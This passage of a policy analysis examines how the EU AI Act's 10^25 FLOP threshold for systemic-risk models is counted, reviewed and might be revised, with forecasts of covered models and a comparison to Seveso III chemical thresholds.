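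The second reading is better. The attempts contribute to the model's capabilities and closely resemble private synthetic data, for which the annex includes even the samples that developers discard. But a provider could argue that the Commission would have named such a common method if it had meant to include all of it. A smaller question is whether running the reward model counts. The annex exempts the compute used to train it but does not expressly exempt the compute used to run it, and scoring 8 trillion tokens takes some compute.

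The Commission could settle both questions with one sentence in a revised annex. If it exempted the attempts, this model would lose the presumption, as would others that are above the threshold only because of reinforcement learning. Such a sentence would affect more models as developers rely more on this method.

Under the annex's treatment of distillation, even a small model can exceed the threshold. Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters is trained on 5 trillion tokens generated by a model with a trillion parameters. Training the small model takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The annex exempts the compute used to train the large model but counts the compute used to generate private training data, which here is 10^25 FLOP. The small model's total is therefore 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold, and 98% of it comes from running the large model.

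If the provider made the text public, the total would fall to 2.4 × 10^23, about a fortieth of the threshold. The Commission's reason for this exemption is that public synthetic text may be impossible to tell apart from other public text, so a developer who collects it cannot know how much compute went into it. This is a fair reason to exempt later users of the text, but a poor one to exempt the company that generated it, as the annex also does, because that company knows the figure exactly.

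Merging models has the opposite effect. A developer can average the parameters of two models with the same architecture, which takes very little computation, but the annex counts the compute used to train both. Two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each are below the threshold, but the merged model counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and is above it, even if it performs no better than either.

A model can also cross the threshold after its release. The guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the first large training run as part of that model's lifecycle, so providers below the threshold have to keep counting the compute they use. If a provider released a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and used another 3 × 10^24 on updates, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^25 while customers were already using the model.

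The Commission could change some of these rules more easily than others. Under Recital 111, the total includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, so guidelines that exempted all synthetic data would contradict the legislators' explanation. The recital does not similarly support the exemptions for reward models and for the parent models used in distillation. The Commission can withdraw or amend the guidelines whenever experience or the market seems to require it.

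The annex also gives providers leeway through the 30% margin of error and their choice of estimation method. One permitted method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 30 days at 40% of peak speed, the result is 1.03 × 10^25. At 39% it is slightly under 10^25. An amendment to the counting rule that moved totals by a few per cent would be too small to distinguish from this uncertainty, but the treatment of private synthetic data can change a total fortyfold.

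### Designating or releasing one model at a time

The Commission can also change coverage by designating a single model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII to judge whether the model is equivalent to the most advanced ones. It could, for example, designate a model that used only 6 × 10^24 FLOP but performs as well as much larger ones because its developer had better data.

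A designated provider has the heavier duties from the moment the Commission informs it. Under *Article 52* of the Act, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated a model or published the list.

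A provider can also try to rebut the presumption for its own model, but the guidelines make this fairly difficult. The evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the provider cannot rely on built-in safeguards, because the Commission regards those as managing the risk rather than proving there is none. The heavier duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case.

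When the Commission decides whether to accept a provider's argument, it will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a better chance than one at 10^26 FLOP. If the Commission routinely accepted arguments for models just above the threshold, the threshold would in effect rise without an amendment. But each provider would still have to notify, present its evidence and comply in the meantime, so with dozens of models this would be a poor substitute for raising the threshold. It would also depend on officials continuing to accept these arguments.

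### The Commission's review, 2024 to 2026

The Commission has treated the 10^25 threshold as provisional almost from the start. In its December 2024 questions and answers, it wrote that the Act "initially" laid down this threshold and that the AI Office would continuously monitor developments. Training a model with that much compute then cost tens of millions of euros. From September 2024 to June 2025, the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), ran a pool of experts on how to classify models. It published six of their reports in October 2025, including the one by Erben and colleagues on compute thresholds.

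In January 2025, the news service MLex reported on a French document that asked the Commission to update the threshold by 2 August 2025, when the duties would begin to apply (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). France also wanted new criteria and indicators. The Commission published its guidelines two weeks before that date, but guidelines cannot amend the number in Article 51.

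At the end of July, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, the Commission intended to brief member states on updating the threshold at a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, combined with a rebuttal mechanism. It is unclear whether the briefing took place, and no published amendment followed.

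Bertuzzi also reported that the Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider plans to simplify EU digital law. This made legal sense because the Commission could change the threshold by delegated act without reopening the Act. It also avoided tying the change to the timetable of a bill that Parliament and the Council were under pressure to finish.

By February 2026, the Commission had listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year, though this did not commit it to changing the number. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised the internal Commission note containing the list, which MLex had seen. The first item was an act on procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission had given lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, although it was uncertain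 whether this ruled out adopting them in 2026.

Two months later it had still made no commitment. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and governments had urged an update and that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months. He said the threshold was based on technology from two and a half years earlier. He also saw a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable. A company planning a training run needs to know which duties will apply when the run finishes, but companies had been reading for more than a year that the threshold might change.

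Parliament and the Council then had an opportunity to change the threshold themselves through the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended dozens of provisions of the AI Act. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council adopted its decision on 29 June, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July. It amended no article between Articles 50 and 56, so Article 51, which contains the threshold, is unchanged. It rewrote the parts of Article 97 on duration, revocation and objections, but only to add new powers to the lists. The Commission's power over the threshold still runs from August 2024.

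This is weak evidence that the legislators approved of 10^25. The Omnibus dealt mainly with deadlines and paperwork for high-risk systems, and governments that wanted a new threshold had been asking the Commission for it. But the legislators did again leave changes to the threshold to the Commission, which had by then held that power for almost two years without using it.

The original threshold was therefore still in place when enforcement began. On 29 August 2026, less than a month after gaining its enforcement powers, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security and outside evaluation. It sent another set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training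 content.

The guidelines do not appear to have changed either. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates guidelines on the scope of the general-purpose rules to 18 July 2026, but this is probably an error, since the Commission published the existing ones on 18 July 2025. The July consolidated text does not rule out a later delegated act, because one the Commission adopted in the autumn might still be in its objection period. There seem to be no reports of such an act or of a draft.

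## Should the compute threshold rise or fall, and how many models would each choice cover?

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. It has to rise if it is meant to single out the most advanced models, because developers use several times more compute for their largest models each year. It has to fall if it is meant to catch every model above a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms let developers reach that level with less compute. Keeping it at 10^25 FLOP achieves neither aim for long, because the Act covers more models every year while increasingly capable ones stay below the threshold.

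### Three years of change in each direction

Parliament and the Council agreed on the Act in December 2023, so the figure is almost three years old. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year, and Erben and colleagues put it at four- to fivefold. At the higher rate, a threshold that kept pace with the largest models for three years would be

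10^25 × 5^3 = 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP.

Better algorithms pull the other way. Suppose developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same capability. A threshold fixed to what a 10^25 model could do at the start would then be

10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

A threefold yearly gain in efficiency is the low end of the published estimates. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments might restrain AI development, cites yearly gains from 3-fold to 60-fold. The table repeats the calculation for other rates, including 4.6-fold growth in compute, the trend that the research organisation Epoch AI uses in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The tenfold efficiency gain is a round figure within Barnett's range.

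| What the threshold follows | Yearly rate | After one year (FLOP) | After three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest models | 4 | 4 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| Largest models | 4.6 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 9.7 × 10^26 |
| Largest models | 5 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^27 |
| Fixed capability | 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Fixed capability | 10 | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| Fixed capability | 60 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

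The three results for a rising threshold are within a factor of two of each other, while those for a falling one span a factor of 8,000. Outsiders can estimate how much compute a model used, but measuring efficiency at the same scale would mean training very large models with both old and new methods, which Erben and colleagues call prohibitively expensive. A regulator who wanted to hold capability constant would therefore have little idea how fast to lower the threshold.

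The falling threshold would also reach the 10^23 FLOP line the Commission uses for general-purpose models. That would take a little over four years at a threefold annual gain, and less than 14 months at a sixtyfold one. From then on, the Act would presume that practically every general-purpose model had high-impact capabilities. After three years at the sixtyfold rate, a single H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed could reach the threshold in about a day and a half.

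### The argument for 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think 10^25 also catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their main concern is the regulator's capacity. A thorough evaluation takes skilled staff, who have less time for a new and poorly understood model if they must also deal with dozens of old ones.

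The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising the threshold, because Heim and Koessler, like the Commission, read "the most advanced models" as a group that changes over time. If the legislators had meant the most advanced models on a particular date, they would have named the date for legal certainty. GPT-4 was among the most advanced models in 2023 but is now far behind them, so a threshold that still covers it no longer fits the definition.

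*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, urged the Commission to raise the threshold to the same number, 10^26, ideally before the duties began on 2 August 2025. It argued that the current threshold is too blunt and covers less capable models than the legislators intended.

The submission also asked the Commission to stop counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, on the grounds that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset and cannot isolate the compute behind the part they keep. Together, the two changes would raise the effective threshold more than tenfold for models trained on private synthetic data. For example, a model that used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, including 3 × 10^25 to generate such data, would exceed a threshold of 10^26 under the present counting rule. Without the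 synthetic data, its total would be 9 × 10^25 and the presumption would not apply.

Bertuzzi gives no figure for the higher threshold that France and Germany wanted. *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, which presents German industry's position, also calls for revised thresholds. Relieving European companies would take much less than a tenfold increase. On a list of large models that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025, the only EU developer is the French company Mistral, whose two listed models were trained with an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have excluded both. A threshold of 10^26 would also have excluded most of the American models on the list, although a European company planning bigger models would want the higher threshold.

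When the legislators chose 10^25, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered far fewer models. The United States used 10^26 for reporting duties in an executive order of October 2023, since revoked, and Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that it probably covered no existing model. They described the American approach as aimed at models beyond the frontier and the European one at models already there. The frontier has since passed 10^26, so adopting that figure now would keep the EU's original aim of covering models at the frontier.

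### The argument for a lower or unchanged threshold

A model that can help someone plan an attack on a water supply is just as dangerous after a rival builds a better one. If the Act is meant to make developers test for such abilities, the threshold should fall as the compute needed to produce them falls. Barnett applies this logic to a much stricter scheme, in which governments ban training above a compute limit and have to lower the limit once developers can train a dangerous model below it. The AI Act does not ban training above 10^25, so its regulators can tolerate missing more dangerous models, but the same reasoning applies to its testing duties.

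Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency gains only set an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall. The danger of a given capability can shrink if defenders benefit from AI more than attackers do, or if institutions get better at handling misuse and failures. Malicious users may also become fewer, or more numerous, for reasons unrelated to AI. A simple formula captures the argument:

T = 10^25 × (a / e)^t,

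where T is the threshold after t years and e is the yearly efficiency gain. The remaining term, a, is the yearly growth in the capability that society can safely absorb, measured by the compute it would have taken to reach that capability at the start. If a is 1, society doesn't adapt at all and the threshold falls as fast as algorithms improve. If a equals e, it stays where it is, and if a is larger, it rises.

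The next table works backwards from four thresholds, assuming a threefold efficiency gain. The middle column compares a model just below each threshold after three years with a model just below 10^25 at the start.

| Threshold after three years (FLOP) | Equivalent compute, relative to the start | Yearly adaptation needed (a) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 × 10^23 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^25 | 27 times | 3 |
| 10^26 | 270 times | 6.5 |
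| 1.25 × 10^27 | 3,375 times | 15 |

By this standard, keeping the threshold at 10^25 therefore already relaxes the rule considerably. Raising it to 10^26 makes sense if society has adapted very quickly, or if the most advanced models are dangerous mainly because nobody understands them yet. The second reason seems better because it fits the Act's definition, while the first depends on a, which nobody has measured.

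Better understanding could also justify raising the threshold. Regulators impose duties on new models partly as a precaution, and Heim and Koessler expect a precautionary threshold to rise as tests show which models are harmless. They note that Article 51(3) omits both this reason and society's adaptation. It does include more efficient hardware, which they suspect reflects a misunderstanding. Such hardware does not make a 10^25 model more capable, but it lets more companies afford to train one. A regulator might raise the threshold to spare those companies, but this would mean accepting more risk.

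A serious practical drawback of lowering the threshold is that it would also cover outdated models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that three notable models had used more than 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2021. A threshold of 3.7 × 10^23 would cover all three, even though their methods are now five years old, because compute alone cannot distinguish an efficient new model from an inefficient old one. Erben and colleagues suggest that a lower threshold might need a date attached to exclude old models. They would lower it only as a last resort and would deal with capable models trained with little compute in other ways. The Commission can already designate such models one at a time, which works for a handful but would be slow if hundreds qualified.

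There is still a reasonable case for keeping the threshold at 10^25 a while longer. It gives regulators a margin for error while they learn which capabilities are dangerous, and a provider whose model is no longer among the most capable can try to rebut the presumption. The burden falls on providers and on the authority, which has to read every file.

### Reasoning models and post-training

The same amount of compute can add much more capability in one part of training than in another. Heim and Koessler cite research suggesting that post-training, the work done on a model after its main training run, can improve it as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. In 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. They recommended counting only the main run, partly because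 later work added little to the total.

Reasoning models have weakened that argument. Developers train them, usually by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in many steps before answering, so they use far more compute for each answer. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of its compute budget for the reasoning model R1 on post-training. That share counts towards the Act's total, on the better reading of the guidelines. The compute that customers use for long answers does not count, although it can raise performance considerably.

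For example, a developer might use 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the main run and 2 × 10^24 for post-training. The presumption would not apply, because the total is exactly 10^25 FLOP and the presumption covers only models above that figure. If the post-training improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in main-run compute, the model would perform like one with a main run of 4 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP and no post-training.

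How much this matters again depends on the threshold's aim. When all leading developers use similar techniques, their models improve together, and compute still ranks them roughly. Heim and Koessler expected post-training to improve models gradually, without letting any skip several generations of growth in compute. For a threshold tied to a fixed capability, they suggested a safety buffer of about a factor of ten to allow for later improvements. A regulator who thought danger began at 10^25 operations would set the threshold at 10^24.

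Ranking models by training compute already produces errors. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, and estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25. The small models are much better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming.

A worse problem would arise if developers stopped training larger base models and kept improving old ones with post-training that uses little compute. Capabilities would then rise while total compute barely rose. Erben and colleagues concede that no threshold could fix this, because one low enough to cover the improved models would also cover many ordinary ones. They saw no sign of such a shift in 2025.

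Another study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring capability directly, by combining results from a varied set of benchmarks into a single score. That score would probably put o3-mini above GPT-4, but notifications before training would still have to rely on compute.

### Models above each line in mid-2025

Epoch AI searched recent releases, benchmark rankings and popular downloads for models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Its mid-2025 list has 33 models, and Epoch could not rule out another 22. Only two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. On these figures, raising the threshold to 10^26 would have removed the presumption from at least 23 of the 33 models. Eight of the 33 have no numerical estimate, so some of them might also exceed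 10^26.

Most leading developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI rates nine of its 33 compute estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. The developers of several closed models have disclosed too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch AI estimates their compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the closed model's compute from its score.

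The method was tested on models whose compute is known, by hiding each figure in turn and estimating it from the scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly placing it above the threshold. The estimate for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro is 1.6 × 10^25, so an average error would put the true figure at either 7 × 10^24 or 3.5 × 10^25.

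The method is least useful for new models. Better algorithms raise scores without extra compute, so it tends to overestimate the compute used in recent training runs. Epoch AI does not apply it to reasoning models. Epoch AI still included OpenAI's o1 and o3 because they were probably built on a base model at least as capable as GPT-4o, and because OpenAI had enough chips.

Estimates near a threshold also involve some judgement. Inflection, an American company, said it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead lists the model at 10^25 FLOP, because Inflection had reported that amount for its predecessor, which Inflection-2.5 outperforms. Claude Opus 4 could fall on either side of a 10^26 threshold, since its plausible range is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

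The Commission should be able to estimate compute more accurately than this, because providers must give it their own figures. But Erben and colleagues found that hardware-based and parameter-based estimates can differ by up to a factor of two when some of the inputs are guesses. A model estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP by one method might therefore be below the 10^25 threshold by the other.

Later counts are hard to trust. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) says that Epoch AI's count of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP rose from 12 on 20 April 2026 to more than 30 on 2 May. Neither number is a plausible total, since Epoch AI had already counted 30 in April 2025. The article also says that training compute grows 44-fold a year, about ten times the usual estimate. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens more models to cross the threshold within months, which is more consistent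 with the trend.

### Forecasts to 2028

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed each threshold by projecting the total supply of compute and dividing it among models. They assume the compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a 3.4-fold forecast and a 6.3-fold historical rate. They assign 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to research and to running models for users.

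They divide the training compute using a pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models ten times larger received roughly ten times as much compute in total. They also assume that each year's largest model takes between 5% and 50% of the training compute. They run the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

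| Threshold (FLOP) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

On the median figures, raising the threshold to 10^26 at the end of 2026 would remove the presumption from about 53 models and leave 24 covered. By the end of 2028, the higher threshold would cover 81 models, slightly more than the 10^25 threshold would cover at the end of 2026. The tenfold increase would therefore delay the growth in coverage by about two years.

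Raising the threshold to 10^26 would not restore the Act's original selectivity. Only four notable models had exceeded 10^25 by the end of 2023, when the legislators settled on that figure, and a threshold of 10^26 would cover about six times as many at the end of 2026. A threshold of 10^27 would cover about two models. Erben and colleagues' target of 10 to 20 models falls between these two counts, closer to the count for 10^26.

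Lowering the threshold to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP would have a much larger effect, because the Act's heaviest duties would then probably apply to hundreds of models. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Some of those would fall below the lower threshold, but developers have released more models of this size since then.

The forecast for 10^25 was close to the actual count in mid-2025. Epoch AI's list had 33 models, and the midpoint between the forecast's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 was 34. Kumar and Manning also checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every observed count was within its 90% range. This is weaker support for the forecast than the considerable evidence they call it, because they had fitted the method to data from those same years and some ranges were very wide, such as 36 to 128 models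 above 10^23 in 2023.

Epoch AI made its own forecast by projecting the size of the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year. It expects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 give about 10 and 80. The agreement between the medians is only modestly reassuring because both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models.

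That database leaves out many smaller models, including more than half of the 324 above 10^23. This matters little near the frontier, but as the frontier advances, more models above 10^25 will be too ordinary to count as notable. The medians for 10^25 in 2028 are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. By contrast, Erben and colleagues used what they called aggressive projections when they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 by 2026. The caption to their chart gives a range of 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide to be very useful.

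None of these totals is the number of models whose providers have duties under the Act. The models counted include some Chinese ones available only in China and some old ones no longer on the market. Kumar and Manning did not count modified models, although a company that substantially modifies a model may have duties of its own. They were also unsure whether the Act covered video generators, but the Commission's guidelines have since included them.

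Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold set relative to the largest training run. A threshold at a tenth of the largest model's compute would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90% ranges run from 6 to 35. A fixed threshold of 10^25 would cover about 32 new models in 2026 and 48 in 2028.

The median is stable largely because their method divides compute among models in the same proportions every year, so the number near the top hardly changes however much the total grows. Real counts have been less steady, with 7 models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Epoch AI projects 11 notable models a year in that range by 2030, with 3 and 56 in its low and high scenarios. A relative threshold would probably keep the numbers manageable, but it could still cover several times more models than expected if many companies caught up with the leader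 in the same year.

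## Who controls revision in each regime?

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold itself, but it can only propose that Parliament and the Council change the tonnages in Annex I of Seveso III. However, it decides on harmonised classifications under CLP, so it can move a substance from a 50-tonne threshold to a 5-tonne one without amending Annex I.

| | Seveso III tonnage | Harmonised class under CLP | AI Act compute threshold |
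|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Commission | National authority, or in some cases a company | Commission |
| Who must advise | Economic and Social Committee, Committee of the Regions | ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment, then national experts | National experts |
| Who decides | Parliament and Council together | Commission | Commission |
| Who can block | Parliament or Council, by withholding agreement | Parliament or Council, by objecting | Parliament or Council, by objecting |

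A delegated act is much harder to block than a law. A law setting a new tonnage needs the support of governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so four or more governments representing 40% could stop it. Governments can stop a delegated act setting a new classification or compute threshold only if those objecting represent at least 65%. In Parliament, an objection to a delegated act needs a majority of all 720 members, not just of those voting, so 300 votes against out of 500 could defeat a new tonnage but not a delegated act.

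The regimes also differ in whether a government can start the process. Germany began the reclassification of nitric acid by submitting a dossier, and submitted another when the resulting classification did not suit diluted acid. No government can start a revision of the AI Act's compute threshold in this way. When France and Germany wanted a higher threshold in 2025, they could only ask the Commission to act.

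### How the legislators kept Annex I

Under Seveso II, the Commission could update Annexes II to VI with the approval of national officials, but not Annex I. According to the memorandum that EU Monitor reproduces, the Commission's December 2010 proposal would have let it adapt all seven annexes by delegated act, including the tonnages.

The Commission wanted the power to correct the automatic effects of reclassification under CLP, which would occur whether or not a substance could cause a major accident. It could have exempted a substance throughout the EU, or added one that the hazard categories did not cover. National authorities could also have exempted individual sites. With its new powers, the Commission might have exempted weak nitric acid within months of a reclassification.

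Annex VII was meant to contain the criteria for exemptions, but it was empty. The Commission planned to add them through a delegated act by 30 June 2013, so Parliament and the Council would have had to approve the exemptions without knowing the criteria for granting them.

The environment committee of the European Parliament (2011) rejected much of this in October 2011. It accepted delegated acts for Annexes II to VI and for a list of exempted substances, but not for the hazard categories, the named substances or the exemption criteria. The committee argued that changes to the categories and named substances could greatly affect the law's scope, and that adding substances could be expensive for industry. It also saw little need for speed, because a national government worried about an unlisted substance could act on its own while the EU legislated. It considered the exemption criteria an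 essential part of the law because they determined how far exemptions could go, and it filled the empty annex with criteria that the Commission had adopted under Seveso II.

At least one member had wanted to delegate less. In *76 Amendments of Michèle RIVASI related to 2010/0377(COD)*, Rivasi also left out of the delegation Annex V, which lists what the public must be told about a site.

The committee was not entirely consistent, because another of its amendments would have let the Commission lower a threshold by delegated act after a national government raised a concern. Lowering a threshold from 50 tonnes to 5 can bring as many sites into scope as adding a new substance, so the argument about scope applies equally to both. The amendment would have let the Commission lower thresholds quickly but not raise them, which may have appealed to members who cared most about safety.

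The Council's reasons are harder to establish. Parltrack's *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances*, a record of the bill's progress, summarises two Council debates in 2011. In June, the governments had not settled the exemptions or the use of delegated acts, though they expected any delegation to be time-limited and to renew automatically. In December, they still disagreed on some key elements. The summaries do not identify which governments took which side.

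Parliament approved the resulting compromise on 14 June 2012 by 593 votes to 12, with six abstentions. The compromise gave the Commission less than the committee had offered. It dropped the power to lower thresholds and the list of exemptions, leaving only the legislative route in Article 4. The committee's reasons for protecting the categories and criteria do not explain why the negotiators also removed the delegated exemptions it had accepted. The Council may have wanted them removed, or the negotiators may have traded them for something else.

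The compromise also dropped a useful safeguard, the committee's proposal that the Commission assess, within six months of each adaptation of CLP, whether Annex I needed to change. Under that rule, the Commission would have had to consider the Seveso thresholds for isophorone diisocyanate soon after the 23rd adaptation. The adopted Directive has only a recital saying that the assessment of possible exclusions should start swiftly after a reclassification. Article 29 also required the Commission to assess the Directive's scope once, in a report due by September 2020.

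The loss of delegated power soon limited how the Commission could act on skin exposure. When the Council approved the Directive, the Commission declared that it would keep studying major accidents involving substances in Category 3 for skin exposure, which the legislators had left out, and that it might propose adding them. Under its original draft, it could have tried to add them by delegated act. The Commission does not appear to have proposed adding them since.

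### What the Commission can still change in Seveso III

Under Article 25, the Commission may adapt only Annexes II to VI, and only to reflect technical progress. These annexes cover, among other things, the contents of safety reports and emergency plans and the criteria for reporting accidents. The adaptations may not substantially change what operators and governments must do. For example, the Commission could ask operators to describe a new type of safety equipment in their safety reports, but it could not use Annex II to make lower-tier sites produce safety reports.

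The controls in Article 26 of Seveso III are close to those in the AI Act. The Commission holds its delegated powers for renewable five-year periods, the first of which began on 13 August 2012. The main difference is that Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act, or four if one of them asks for more time, while the AI Act gives them three months, or six with an extension.

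The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2017)122* (2017) reported that the Commission had adopted no delegated acts under the Directive in almost five years, because the Directive had applied only since June 2015 and the Commission had seen no need to update the annexes. On the five-year cycle, the current delegation period ends on 13 August 2027, and the next report is due by 13 November 2026.

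### The treaty limit on delegation

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows legislators to delegate power over only the "non-essential elements" of a law. They must also define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegated power. These limits are meant to keep the main political choices with the institutions that voters and national governments control.

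The Court of Justice explained the limit in a 2012 case about surveillance of the EU's sea borders. A provision is essential if adopting it requires political choices that weigh conflicting interests, or if it interferes with fundamental rights so much that the legislature must be involved. The Court decides this on objective grounds, so Parliament and the Council cannot make an essential matter delegable by calling it technical.

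Parliament's committee described Annex I of Seveso III as containing "fundamental elements", according to Parltrack. This was a political judgement about one law, and no court tested it. But it raises the question of whether the AI Act's legislators should have delegated control over the threshold that brings models under the heaviest duties.

One can reasonably argue that this threshold is essential too. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast, raising it to 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 would exempt most of the models it would otherwise cover. The choice also involves conflicting interests, since some governments want to ease the burden on their own companies while some researchers want a lower threshold to catch dangerous models. Article 51(3) offers little guidance on how to weigh these interests. Article 7, by contrast, lets the Commission add to the list of high-risk uses of AI only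 after considering many criteria, such as the severity of possible harm and how easily people could reverse it.

Even so, the threshold probably fits within the treaty limit. Parliament and the Council made the main choice themselves when they imposed the heaviest duties on models with high-impact capabilities and defined those capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The compute threshold only creates a presumption about which models qualify, so a new figure would not change the legal category. A Seveso tonnage has more legal force because it alone defines the category.

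The limit would matter if the Commission chose an extreme threshold. On current trends, no model would exceed 10^30 FLOP before about 2030, so a threshold that high would suspend a presumption the legislators chose to create. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would be too broad, covering nearly every general-purpose model. A court could reasonably annul either. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, supported by evidence about current frontier models, would be much easier to defend.

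### The advisers

ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment must give its opinion on a proposal for a harmonised classification within 18 months of receiving it. The Commission cannot skip this step, but the opinion is not binding. National governments nominate the committee's members, who serve as experts.

The AI Act's scientific panel has no comparable role in changing the compute threshold. Article 51 requires the European Commission to have regard to the panel only when an alert about a particular model may lead to its designation. Article 68 gives the panel more general tasks, including advising on the classification of models with systemic risk and helping to develop benchmarks. The Commission could therefore ask the panel whether the 10^25 threshold is still suitable, but it doesn't have to, and it could adopt a new number without waiting for an answer.

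The Commission must consult experts chosen by national governments. These experts may know a great deal about AI, but some of the governments have already taken a position on the threshold. The recital about consulting independent scientists does not bind the Commission.

A company that wants to check the Commission's classification of a chemical can compare it with a published opinion on the same evidence, but there may be no such opinion for the compute threshold. The Joint Research Centre has published a study in which Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26, but the Commission is not obliged to explain why it disagrees.

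Requiring an opinion from the scientific panel would be a clear improvement, as long as the question was narrow enough. The chemicals committee decides whether evidence meets existing criteria. The scientific panel could similarly estimate how many models exceed each possible threshold and how well compute predicts their capabilities. It has no special authority to decide how many companies the AI Office should supervise or how much risk the public should accept. Those choices belong with the Commission, and Parliament and the Council need to see its reasons.

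### Coal-tar pitch in court

Courts provide a further check. In 2013 the Spanish company Bilbaína de Alquitranes and others challenged the Commission's classification of high-temperature coal-tar pitch, a black residue used to bind the carbon in industrial electrodes. The Commission had put it in the most severe categories for harm to aquatic life. For those categories, the Seveso thresholds are 100 tonnes for the lower tier and 200 for the upper, so a plant with 150 tonnes of pitch and no other dangerous substance could enter the lower tier.

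The Committee for Risk Assessment treated the pitch as a mixture and applied the M-factor rule to 16 of its hydrocarbons. The total was well above the 25% needed for the most severe category.

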